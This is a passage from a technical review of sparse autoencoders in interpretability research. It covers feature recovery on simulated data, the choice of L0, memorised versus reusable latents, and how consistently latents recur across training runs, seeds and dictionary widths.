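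The same crowding makes it hard to tell which features are active, even with an encoder that has the true directions. Suppose the encoder measures how far each activation vector extends along each feature's direction. An active feature of strength 1 gives an output of about 1. The 20 active features also produce random outputs for the inactive ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will then have a higher output than a typical active feature, which makes it surprising that TopK found the directions.

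Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they did not test this. The data may also have suited TopK, since the number of active features per input has a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so always using 20 latents is nearly right on every input. They call TopK's success an artefact of the simplified setup, because on a real language model TopK had no comparable advantage over SAEs with random parts.

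Korznikov and colleagues also argue that recovery would be harder on more realistic data, since real features are correlated and theirs were independent. But their features overlapped unusually heavily. In 100 dimensions, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.36, positive or negative, with its nearest neighbour. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that the figure would be only about 0.15 for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Overlap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions and rises only slowly with the number of features, so a realistic ratio of features to dimensions produces unrealistically high overlap in a small space. The failure of three designs here is therefore weak evidence about how many features they miss in a language model, but much stronger evidence that explained variance cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features.

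### When L0 is too low

The SAEs in those experiments had the correct L0, which nobody knows for a real network. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the effect of setting L0 incorrectly. They simulated 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features fired with random correlations, and 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

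An example with two features shows why. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 15% of inputs and together on 10%, and only one latent may be active at a time. With one latent for each feature, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the first latent about 27 degrees towards the second feature adds an error of 0.2 when the first feature occurs alone, but reduces the error from 1 to 0.2 when both occur, so the average falls to 0.05. The mixing here comes from the limit on how many latents can be active, whereas in the earlier example of hedging it occurred because a feature had no latent.

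In the experiment with 50 features, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88 at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved for a simple case that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training moves away from it. In a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average, an SAE that started at the correct solution left it when they set L0 to 1.8.

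The latents for the other four features gained a positive amount of the one feature when it was positively correlated with them, a negative amount when it was negatively correlated, and none when it was uncorrelated. This makes sense if the latents partly stand in for features that the limit excludes. An active latent indicates which other features are likely to be present, so its direction can include an estimate of them. Most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together, so negative amounts could be everywhere. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

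Earlier work with toy models had found a related error called composed latents, which represent a combination of true features as a single feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2024 post by Till for the finding that SAEs may invent features to increase sparsity. As in absorption, the incentive is that one latent along the sum of two features has a lower L1 penalty than a separate latent for each. When the true features are only separate colours and shapes, an SAE with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by adding a latent for "red triangle".

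These results undermine a standard way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. Below the true L0, a dictionary that mixes features would have lower reconstruction error than the correct one.

### When L0 is too high, and how to choose it

In the experiment with 50 features, some latents mixed features at an L0 of 18, but many were still correct. The extra latents let the SAE reconstruct the same input in several ways, and Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem no longer applies once a dictionary uses more latents than there are active features. But the loss does not favour the wrong solutions over the right one, whereas it does when L0 is too low.

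It is safer to start training an SAE with too high an L0 than too low. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 still learned the correct features. One whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many incorrect latents, apparently because it had become stuck in a poor solution.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 without knowing the features by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary columns. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest when the latents mix features least. In the 50-feature data, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to the true value when they forced the features to overlap by putting them in 40 dimensions. An SAE with only 25 latents had its minimum near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. The right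 L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents also detected known concepts best at roughly that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public SAEs are too sparse, since many have an L0 below 100.

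The test is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average hardly changed over a wide range of L0. In another layer, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others seemed more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. JumpReLU may cope better because each latent has its own threshold. In the toy data, a wide range of values for its penalty λ led to an L0 near the correct 11. A low average alone is not evidence of recovery, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular.

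### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* combines several problems that most toy datasets isolate. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, its strength rises and falls with the parent's, and at most one child of each parent is active at a time. Weak random correlations also link features more generally. The most common feature is active on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%, and an average of 34 features are active on each input.

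The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because language models probably also have more features than their SAEs have latents. Training uses 200 million inputs, so even the rarest feature occurs about 100,000 times. In this respect the test is easier than one on Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data.

None of the five designs tested recovered the features perfectly at any L0 from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs were best at recovering both the features' directions and their activity, with an F1 of about 0.88, although their explained variance was poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally well. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as expected if the additional activations include both occurrences missed at lower L0 and false alarms.

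Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a simple linear rule can detect these features almost perfectly from the activation vectors. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training. That is fair for this dataset, but the SAEs were also too narrow to represent every feature, which by itself encourages hedging. The comparison does not separate the effect of this narrow width from the lack of labels or from faults in particular designs.

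Matching Pursuit SAEs have a stronger encoder than the other designs. They pick the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what remains, much like the search described above for random directions. They explained the most variance of all the designs but recovered both directions and activity poorly. When the experimenters crowded the features into fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, while its recovery got worse. The stronger search could use chance overlaps between directions to reconstruct the data. The uniqueness theorems seem to call for replacing the weak encoder, but doing so can make recovery worse.

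More variation in the features' strengths improved the recovered directions, which fits the argument that a plane of differing strengths determines a direction better than a single point does. But it lowered F1, since a very weak activation is hard to distinguish from interference. The old L1 penalty gave the best directions of any design when strengths varied a great deal, but nobody has explained why. Stronger correlations raised explained variance in most designs and slightly lowered F1, while deeper family trees didn't change the ranking of the designs.

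Across these studies, SAEs recover features best when the features are common, overlap little and vary in strength, and when width and L0 suit the data. SAEs often miss rare features even with the correct width and L0. Crowded or correlated features are more misleading, because an SAE can reconstruct the data well while its latents point in the wrong directions.

### What simulated data leave out

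*SynthSAEBench* presents its dataset as a minimum requirement. Every simulated feature is a straight direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a real network. This argument holds only if the simulation is no harder than reality in other respects, and Korznikov and colleagues' crowded data show that it can easily be harder. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they overlap or how deep their hierarchies go, so the experimenters had to guess.

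Some evidence suggests that the assumptions behind the simulated dataset are sensible. SAEs trained on the dataset show several patterns also seen in real language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well but reconstruct poorly, and SAEs do worse than trained probes. But the same pattern can have different causes. A real SAE might do worse than a probe because of feature hedging, because the network stores the concept along a curve, or because the network has no single feature for it. The simulation includes only the first of these causes.

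A good score in simulation shows that a design can find straight directions under the chosen conditions, but not that a language model is built from such directions or that its later layers use them. It also cannot show that latents are interpretable, because a random direction in 768 dimensions does not mean anything. Chanin (2026) used this dataset in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* to check which common SAE scores track true recovery, but had to leave out the score for written descriptions of latents because the simulated features have no text to describe.

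## Telling memorised features from reusable ones

The SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* are trained on so much simulated data that memorising any one input helps them little. With less data, a latent may represent a few training inputs instead of a feature those inputs share, and the sparsity penalty does not discourage this. Large training sets prevent most of this memorisation, but the latents still depend on the kind of data used.

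### Memorisation in a network and in a dictionary

On the simplest definition, a language model has memorised a passage if it can output it word for word. Using this definition, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorisation increases with model size, repetition in the training data, and prompt length.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that producing a string does not prove that a model memorised it, because a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, and a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. They instead measure memorisation in bits. A model that gives a text probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits. Unintended memorisation is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with a reference model, which stands in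 for general knowledge. If the reference needs 100 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs 30, the trained model has memorised 70 bits. If both need 30, it has memorised nothing, however easily it completes the sentence. For real text, the reference was a larger model whose training data included the same text, so anything the larger model had also memorised counted as general knowledge.

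We can make a similar comparison for a latent by removing it, letting the others adjust their strengths, and measuring how much the reconstruction error rises. Removing a memorised latent raises the error a lot on a few training inputs and hardly at all on new ones, while removing a reusable latent also raises it on new inputs.

A latent for a rare but real feature can fail this test by chance. If a feature occurs once in a million tokens, a test set of a million tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it. We would need about three million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

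A narrow latent can still be reusable. The latent for base64 that encodes ordinary text responds to few inputs, but such inputs keep appearing in new data. Whether a latent for green triangles is reusable depends on whether "new" means more green triangles or new combinations of colour and shape.

A dictionary latent can also be reusable when it matches something the network has memorised. Suppose a language model has memorised a common software licence and has a feature that responds only to its text. A latent that matches this feature helps reconstruct the model's activations on every new web page that includes the licence.

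### Data points in superposition

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied how a small network moves from storing training items to storing features. Their simulated data had 10,000 features. Each was absent with probability 0.999 and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1, so a data point had about ten active features. They rescaled every data point to length one. The network had to compress each data point x into two numbers and then rebuild it:

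h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The matrix W has two rows and 10,000 columns, one column for each feature. The network was trained on datasets of different sizes, and each of the 50,000 updates used the whole dataset.

With few training points, the columns of W were scattered messily, but the points' hidden vectors h formed a regular polygon with one corner per point. The network had put data points in superposition instead of features. With a large dataset, five features formed a pentagon, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995.

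Henighan and colleagues tracked the change by measuring the share of a dimension that each data point received,

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum runs over all data points. For a polygon with T corners in two dimensions, every data point gets 2/T. They applied the same formula to features, using the columns of W. In small datasets the data points had the expected 2/T and the features had very little. In large datasets five features had large shares and the data points had small ones.

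Two data points have only about a 1% chance of sharing any feature, so most pairs are exactly perpendicular. When there are far fewer than 10,000 data points, they are easier to fit into two dimensions than all the features are.

Between these extremes, neither arrangement was clear. Adding training data first raised the loss on new data and then lowered it, a pattern called double descent. The rise also appeared in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

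The paper includes two replications. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but his networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 data points instead of 5,000, and nobody could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent when he used a tenth as many features and made each more common, and when he used other loss functions.

Jermyn then varied how often the features occurred. The networks switched to general features once each feature had appeared in the dataset roughly ten times, whatever its frequency. Changing the penalty on large weights did not affect this threshold. The pattern was less regular in networks with more hidden dimensions.

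He also repeated one data point five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network learned four general features and used the fifth corner of the pentagon for the repeated data point. A network can therefore learn both kinds of feature at once, and even a few repetitions can be enough for it to give a data point its own direction.

Six months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that the confusing middle stage came from a failure of training. When they tried many learning rates, memorising solutions had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 data points, and general features did beyond that. From about 1,000 data points upwards, the best networks memorised clusters of data points with shared features rather than individual points. The researchers asked readers to treat these results as preliminary.

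At 500,000 data points, each feature has appeared about 500 times. Jermyn's figure of ten is therefore the point at which ordinary training switched to general features, not the point at which general features became the best way to fit the training data. Between ten and about 500 appearances, the networks generalised only because training had not found a memorising solution with a lower loss. The clusters also make items harder to distinguish from features, since a unit for several similar data points is partly a general feature.

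Larger models show a similar transition. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that as training data grow, generative models produce fewer memorised outputs and more that are genuinely new. Spurious outputs, which are neither, are most common around this transition. Models with more parameters need more data to reach it because they can store more.

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a language model can store by training it on random bits, which contain nothing general to learn. GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on real text, they showed double descent once the dataset exceeded this capacity. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens. It therefore cannot memorise most of its training text, although it can memorise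 passages that occur often.

### Why a sparsity penalty permits memorised latents

A network can store memorised sequences in superposition very efficiently because, as Henighan and colleagues point out, no two of them occur at the same time, so they cannot interfere. A feature that is active on only one data point is also the sparsest possible, short of never being active.

An SAE's sparsity penalty therefore never discourages a memorised latent. In the toy data above, an SAE needs about ten active latents to represent a data point by its features, but only one if that latent represents the whole data point. With N training inputs, adding such a latent lowers the average L0 by about 9/N. If N is 1,000 and the SAE has thousands of spare latents, it can give every input its own latent and reach an L0 of 1. If N is a billion, each memorised latent lowers the average L0 by only about nine billionths,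 and the SAE gains far more by using the latent for something that occurs in many inputs.

Having far more inputs than latents protects a dictionary against memorisation. In the GPT-2 dictionary described earlier, the average latent is active on 2.6 million of every billion tokens. Dedicating a latent to a single sentence would be a very poor use of such a dictionary.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to find what the network itself has memorised. Suppose the network has a feature for a passage that appears three times in a billion tokens. The feature is real and extremely sparse, but learning it would barely reduce the SAE's training loss. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, a latent for it would usually count as dead after 10 million tokens without activating, and the auxiliary loss would retrain it to represent something else. The rule also removes latents for rare general features.

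### Spiky codes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, describe how memorised items look inside a network. Diffusion models generate images by repeatedly removing noise. To analyse them, Zhang and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a noisy item and has to return the clean one. Theirs computes

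f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

which is an SAE without the offsets. Its training penalises large weights but not active units.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training items, and the items point in sufficiently different directions, there is a solution with one unit for each item, whose weights are a scaled copy of that item. Without the weight penalty, the scale is 1/√(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²), where σ is the noise level. When the network receives a noisy copy of an item of length 1 and σ is 0.2, it returns about 96% of the item on average. Only the item's own unit responds strongly, so they call the code spiky.

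When items form clusters and far outnumber the units, one solution is for the units to learn the main directions of variation in each cluster. Each item then activates several units, and the code is balanced. If the training data contains many copies of some items, the same network can memorise those items, with a separate unit for each, and learn general features for the rest. In experiments on photographs of faces, a network trained on five photographs stored them in its weights, while one trained on 10,000 stored general patterns.

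Zhang and colleagues turned this into a test for memorised images. They recorded the activations in a middle layer of an image generator and calculated their standard deviation, which is high when a few units respond much more strongly than the others. They scored the test by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen memorised image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen new one. The AUC was 0.987 for 500 memorised and 500 new images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 0.995 and 0.998 for two other generators. An earlier method reached 0.986 on Stable Diffusion, but it needs the text prompt.

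The proof requires every pair of stored items to point in somewhat opposite directions, and a space of d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 such items. It therefore does not cover the polygons in Henighan and colleagues' networks, which held many more data points than dimensions. Zhang and colleagues say that similar conclusions hold more generally. The proof also shows only that these solutions exist, and the evidence that training finds them comes from experiments.

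The test does not work on an SAE's codes, because sparsity pressure makes all of them spiky. A TopK SAE with k set to 1 activates one latent per input, whether its latents represent individual items or general features. Spiky codes indicate memorisation only in a network that could have learned balanced ones, so the test is better suited to the network's own activations.

### Counting the cost of the dictionary

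Minimum description length can separate latents that memorise whole items from latents that capture reusable parts by adding the lengths of two messages. The first message lists the active latents and their strengths for every input, and the second gives the dictionary once. A latent that memorises an item shortens the first message for only a few inputs but adds a whole column to the dictionary.

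In the MNIST handwritten-digit comparison described earlier, Ayonrinde and colleagues counted only the first message. They rounded the strengths to about five bits each and calculated the entropy of each latent's strengths, which is the average number of bits an efficient code needs per strength. Most of the bits went to the strengths of the many active latents in the narrowest SAEs, and to identifying which latents were active in the widest. Pen strokes gave the shortest description because they balanced the two.

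The widest dictionaries, whose latents resembled whole digits, came close to memorising the training images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained most of their SAEs for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and had to stop the widest ones early to prevent overfitting. Yet the widest dictionaries reconstructed test images with no more error than dictionaries of strokes, presumably by blending a few similar digits, so only description length distinguished the two.

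Leaving out the second message, which sends the dictionary, is reasonable with enough data, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. If each of the 784 numbers in a latent's dictionary column takes five bits, a dictionary of 10,000 latents adds about 650 bits per image. By comparison, the simple bound gives about 300 bits for an image with 20 active latents from a dictionary of 1,000. Including the dictionary would have put the whole-digit latents at an even greater disadvantage.

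For the coloured shapes, the best code takes about 13.3 bits per input with either dictionary, so the two differ only in the length of the second message. With 768 numbers per direction and eight bits per number, the dictionary of 200 parts takes 1.2 million bits and the dictionary of 10,000 items takes 61 million. The difference is about 6,000 bits per input when spread over 10,000 inputs, but only 0.06 bits per input over a billion.

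The choice of code can reverse the result. With the simpler code that allows any two parts together, the parts dictionary needs two more bits per input, and the item dictionary gives the shorter total description after about 30 million inputs. This can happen only because there are just 10,000 combinations, so each one recurs thousands of times. If most inputs were new combinations, as most sentences are, the item dictionary would have to keep growing, and each new column would take far more bits than it saved.

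### How much data a dictionary needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of training SAEs on less data. They trained four SAE designs on activations from three language models, including Gemma 2 2B. The reference SAEs used 500 million tokens, and the others used random samples of 5, 25 or 50 million.

Reconstruction was slightly worse than the reference with 5 million tokens and generally very close to it with 25 or 50 million. A single latent could detect a known concept about equally well at every budget. Auto-interpretation scores, which measure how well a written description of a latent predicts its activity on new text, did not rise consistently with more data and were sometimes higher with less.

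The latents themselves took longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a smaller-budget SAE with a different latent in the reference, once by comparing encoder directions and once by comparing decoder directions. For a strict match, both comparisons had to choose the same partner, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 each time. For Gemma 2 2B, they found:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
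|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

A pairing between two latents is weak evidence that they mean the same thing. In one weakly aligned pair, the latent from the smaller budget responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting. In a strongly aligned pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

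An SAE that had mostly memorised its 5 million tokens would reconstruct other text badly. The results therefore suggest that its latents were reusable as a group, even though few individually matched the reference. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge to the same latents as the amount of data grows, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. Both conditions are doubtful for real SAEs, as the uniqueness theorems showed.

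The study has weaknesses as a measure of how much data an SAE needs. The reference is another SAE, not a list of true features, so a match does not show that either latent corresponds to a true feature. In two of the three example pairs, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random numbers. If they did, matches may be more frequent than between independent runs.

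The third weakness is that the experiment may not separate the effect of data from that of training time. Ghosh and colleagues write that each activation vector is used once and that the number of training steps is the same for every token budget. With their batch size of 2,048, 500 million tokens would give about 244,000 steps and 5 million about 2,400, so the two statements cannot both be true. If the smaller runs were shorter, some of the mismatch may come from unfinished training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that longer training makes the latents of separate runs more similar.

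### One pass through the data

SAEs for language models usually train on each activation vector only once, unlike the SAEs for MNIST. Each new batch therefore tests the SAE on data it has not yet trained on. Memorising an input lowers the loss later only if the same input, or a very similar one, comes back. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes how language models tend to memorise and overfit after some number of passes over the same data. One small model stopped improving early when its mathematics data repeated about ten times.

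Training for a single pass over the data doesn't remove repetition within it, such as licences and website menus. The latents also depend on the mixture of texts, because training minimises the average loss over that mixture. If the mixture contains little medical text, medical features are rare and few latents represent them. An ordinary held-out test won't reveal this shortage, because the SAE will do as well on new text of the same kind as it did in training.

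*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on medical text alone. Their latents were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in Google's public SAEs for Gemma. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared SAEs trained on general web text with SAEs trained on text from the test's own dataset, which is about words with several meanings. Those trained on web text had higher recall, and the others had higher precision. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that when an SAE is trained on text unlike anything in the network's own training data, its latents may capture quirks of the dataset instead of features of the network.

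Even the choice of tokens from the same text affects the results. When Ghosh and colleagues picked activation vectors that were far apart instead of sampling at random, auto-interpretation scores improved in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. The selected vectors were longer than average, by 29% in the smallest sample.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether latents chosen on one dataset still work on others, using latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. The performance of the best latents from one question-answering dataset varied greatly on others. Some matched a linear probe on the new data, but many did not. For several of the other datasets, the SAE contained good latents that the experimenters had not chosen using the first dataset, so the failure there came from how they chose latents, not from the dictionary.

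*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) considered two reasons classifiers built on latents get worse on a new dataset. The chosen latents might reflect accidental patterns in the first dataset, or they might represent the right concept but respond unreliably to the new data. To test the first explanation, the researchers had a language model rank the latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, but the loss from changing datasets was much larger. They concluded that the latents themselves do not generalise well. However, the ranking relied on written descriptions, so it could have missed an accidental pattern with a plausible description.

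Other results are more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) counted latents that cover a broad category almost completely, with a score above 0.99. It found 479 among about 490,000 latents for an image model, six among the same number of random directions, and none among the model's original 61,000 units. This is good evidence that some latents apply across many kinds of image, although only about one in a thousand does.

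*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that sparsity helped a system for searching medical texts. When the system had no limit on active units, making it wider improved searches on the training dataset but often made them worse on others. With at most 256 active units, the narrowest version was best or tied for best on every dataset. But a version with no sparsity and no extra width often did about as well on new datasets, so the benefit may come from limiting the system's capacity in general rather than from sparsity in particular.

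### Tests and their blind spots

The most direct test compares a latent's contribution on its training data with its contribution on fresh data from the same source. This detects latents for inputs that never recur but misses latents for items that do, such as green triangles. It also needs a great deal of fresh data to rule out memorisation for a rare feature. Comparing total reconstruction error is easier but much weaker, as the whole digits on MNIST show.

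A quicker test is to count the separate documents that activate a latent. A latent active on 2,000 tokens may be memorised if they all come from one document, but is probably reusable if each comes from a different document. The count is misleading unless copies and near-copies are removed first, because a memorised licence also appears in thousands of documents.

A stricter test uses new combinations of familiar parts. We could remove every purple star from an SAE's training data, then check whether the purple latent and the star latent both respond to one. This distinguishes latents for reusable parts from latents for memorised items, even when the items recur. But we have to know the parts in advance, and the test is fair only if the network itself represents a purple star as a combination of colour and shape.

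Testing on a different dataset can reveal that a latent depends on the training mixture, but a poor score may also mean that the concept works differently in the new data or that the experimenters chose the wrong latent. Inactivity on unfamiliar inputs is also ambiguous. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a latent can have few false alarms on new inputs and still detect its concept poorly. On a set of ten kinds of photograph, the best combinations of latents reached an F1 of 0.897, against 0.998 for a classifier trained with labels on the original activations. The two methods did not have equal access to the labels, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the latents missed.

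Description length, when it includes the dictionary, penalises memorised latents and requires no new data. However, it compares whole dictionaries, so it cannot identify which latents are memorised, and the result can depend on the coding scheme. Individual latents can be tested by training a second SAE on a non-overlapping set of documents, since a latent that memorised one document should not reappear in an SAE trained without it. A latent that reappears is unlikely to be memorised. If a latent doesn't reappear, memorisation is only one possible explanation, because many latents also fail to reappear when the data stay the same and only the random seed changes.

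## Whether the same features return across runs, sizes and datasets

Two SAEs trained on the same data and differing only in random seed have shared from under 2% to 92% of their latents, depending on the model, the SAEs' width and design, and what counts as the same latent.

### Matching latents between dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers instead match latents across runs by comparing their directions. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other SAE, while one-to-one matching, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, gives every latent a different partner.

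Most studies count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Chance almost never produces a similarity that high. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.14. But two directions at the cutoff are about 46 degrees apart, and only about half of the squared length of one lies along the other. Some studies compare only the dictionary columns, and others also compare the encoder rows.

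A latent that recurs across runs is unlikely to be an accident of one random seed, but runs with the same data, penalty and width will also share the errors those choices cause. For example, absorption lowers the loss, so every well-trained SAE could have the same gap in its "starts with S" latent. A latent that memorises a common software licence can recur for the same reason.

A real feature can also fail to return. Suppose a network has 100,000 rare features that are about equally useful to an SAE, and each SAE can learn only 10,000 of them, chosen at random. A feature found in one run then has a 10% chance of appearing in the next.

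### The case against a single true dictionary

Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They applied the strict rule that Ghosh and colleagues also used, counting a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same latent in the other SAE. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

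With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia, nine in total, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of having a counterpart in each other SAE, only about 1% would have none. So some latents return in most runs, while others hardly ever do. The latents that fired most often tended to return and those that fired least often did not, although many latents without a counterpart fired more often than typical shared ones.

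Some latents that did not return still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local optima of the SAE loss, and conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a list of the features the model uses.

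In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different widths by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had been missing information. Others could replace latents in the smaller SAE that behaved similarly.

Leask and colleagues also trained "meta-SAEs" on the dictionary columns of other SAEs. For example, a meta-SAE trained on a dictionary of whole coloured shapes could represent the purple-star column as purple plus star. Latents in real SAEs often decomposed in this way into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are neither a complete list nor indivisible. They suggest choosing the width that suits the task, or using other methods to look for a complete set of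 indivisible units.

### What distinguishes the latents that return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents return across runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, using the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar dictionary column. On average, a latent returned in about 75% of them. They called a latent stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it returned in at most 5% (four runs). About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

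Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents matter more than unstable ones. They switched off random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the unstable sets had about 1.6 times as many activations in total. Switching off the unstable sets still reduced explained variance much less and harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions less.

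Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned a "substring", such as "Tro" at the start of a word, in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents mentioned a "phrase" in 32% of cases, compared with 4% for unstable latents. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

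Individual unstable latents rarely return, but as a group their directions seem to occupy a similar region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the stable and unstable groups, roughly the number of dimensions over which each group's directions spread. For equal-sized samples, it was 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable group in one run also described the unstable groups of other runs well. The runs may therefore have divided the same region into different latents.

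However, that region is large. Even 59% of 768 dimensions is about 450, and a random subspace of that size would contain 59% of a typical vector's squared length, so some of the overlap between runs would occur by chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with generated data in 32 dimensions. They spread 80 feature directions over the whole space and put 20 more in a single plane. The latents for the 80 spread-out features returned in nearly every run, but those for the 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. Learning different directions within the plane in each run cannot fully explain the low rate, because among 20 random directions in a plane, at least one is almost always within 45 degrees of any given direction, which is close enough to match at the usual cutoff. So either very few latents lay in the plane or most of them also pointed partly out of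 it. Gerasimov and colleagues say that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable latent.

The unstable share of latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Hardly any latents were stable on a GPT-2 with random weights, so SAE training alone does not produce stable latents.

### Wider dictionaries and different data

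The recovery principle predicts that wider SAEs keep the common features of narrower ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that embed a whole text as a single vector, one from the Gemini family and one from the Nemotron family. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

Peng and colleagues found that 72.6% of the latents for Gemini and 69.4% of those for Nemotron in the SAEs of width 4,096 had a match in all five wider SAEs when compared by direction. Comparing activity instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a persistent latent was more common than a non-persistent one in 80 to 92% of random pairs. Raising the allowed number of active latents from 32 to 128 in the narrower SAE, but not in the wider ones, lowered persistence to 58.7%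 and 63.6%.

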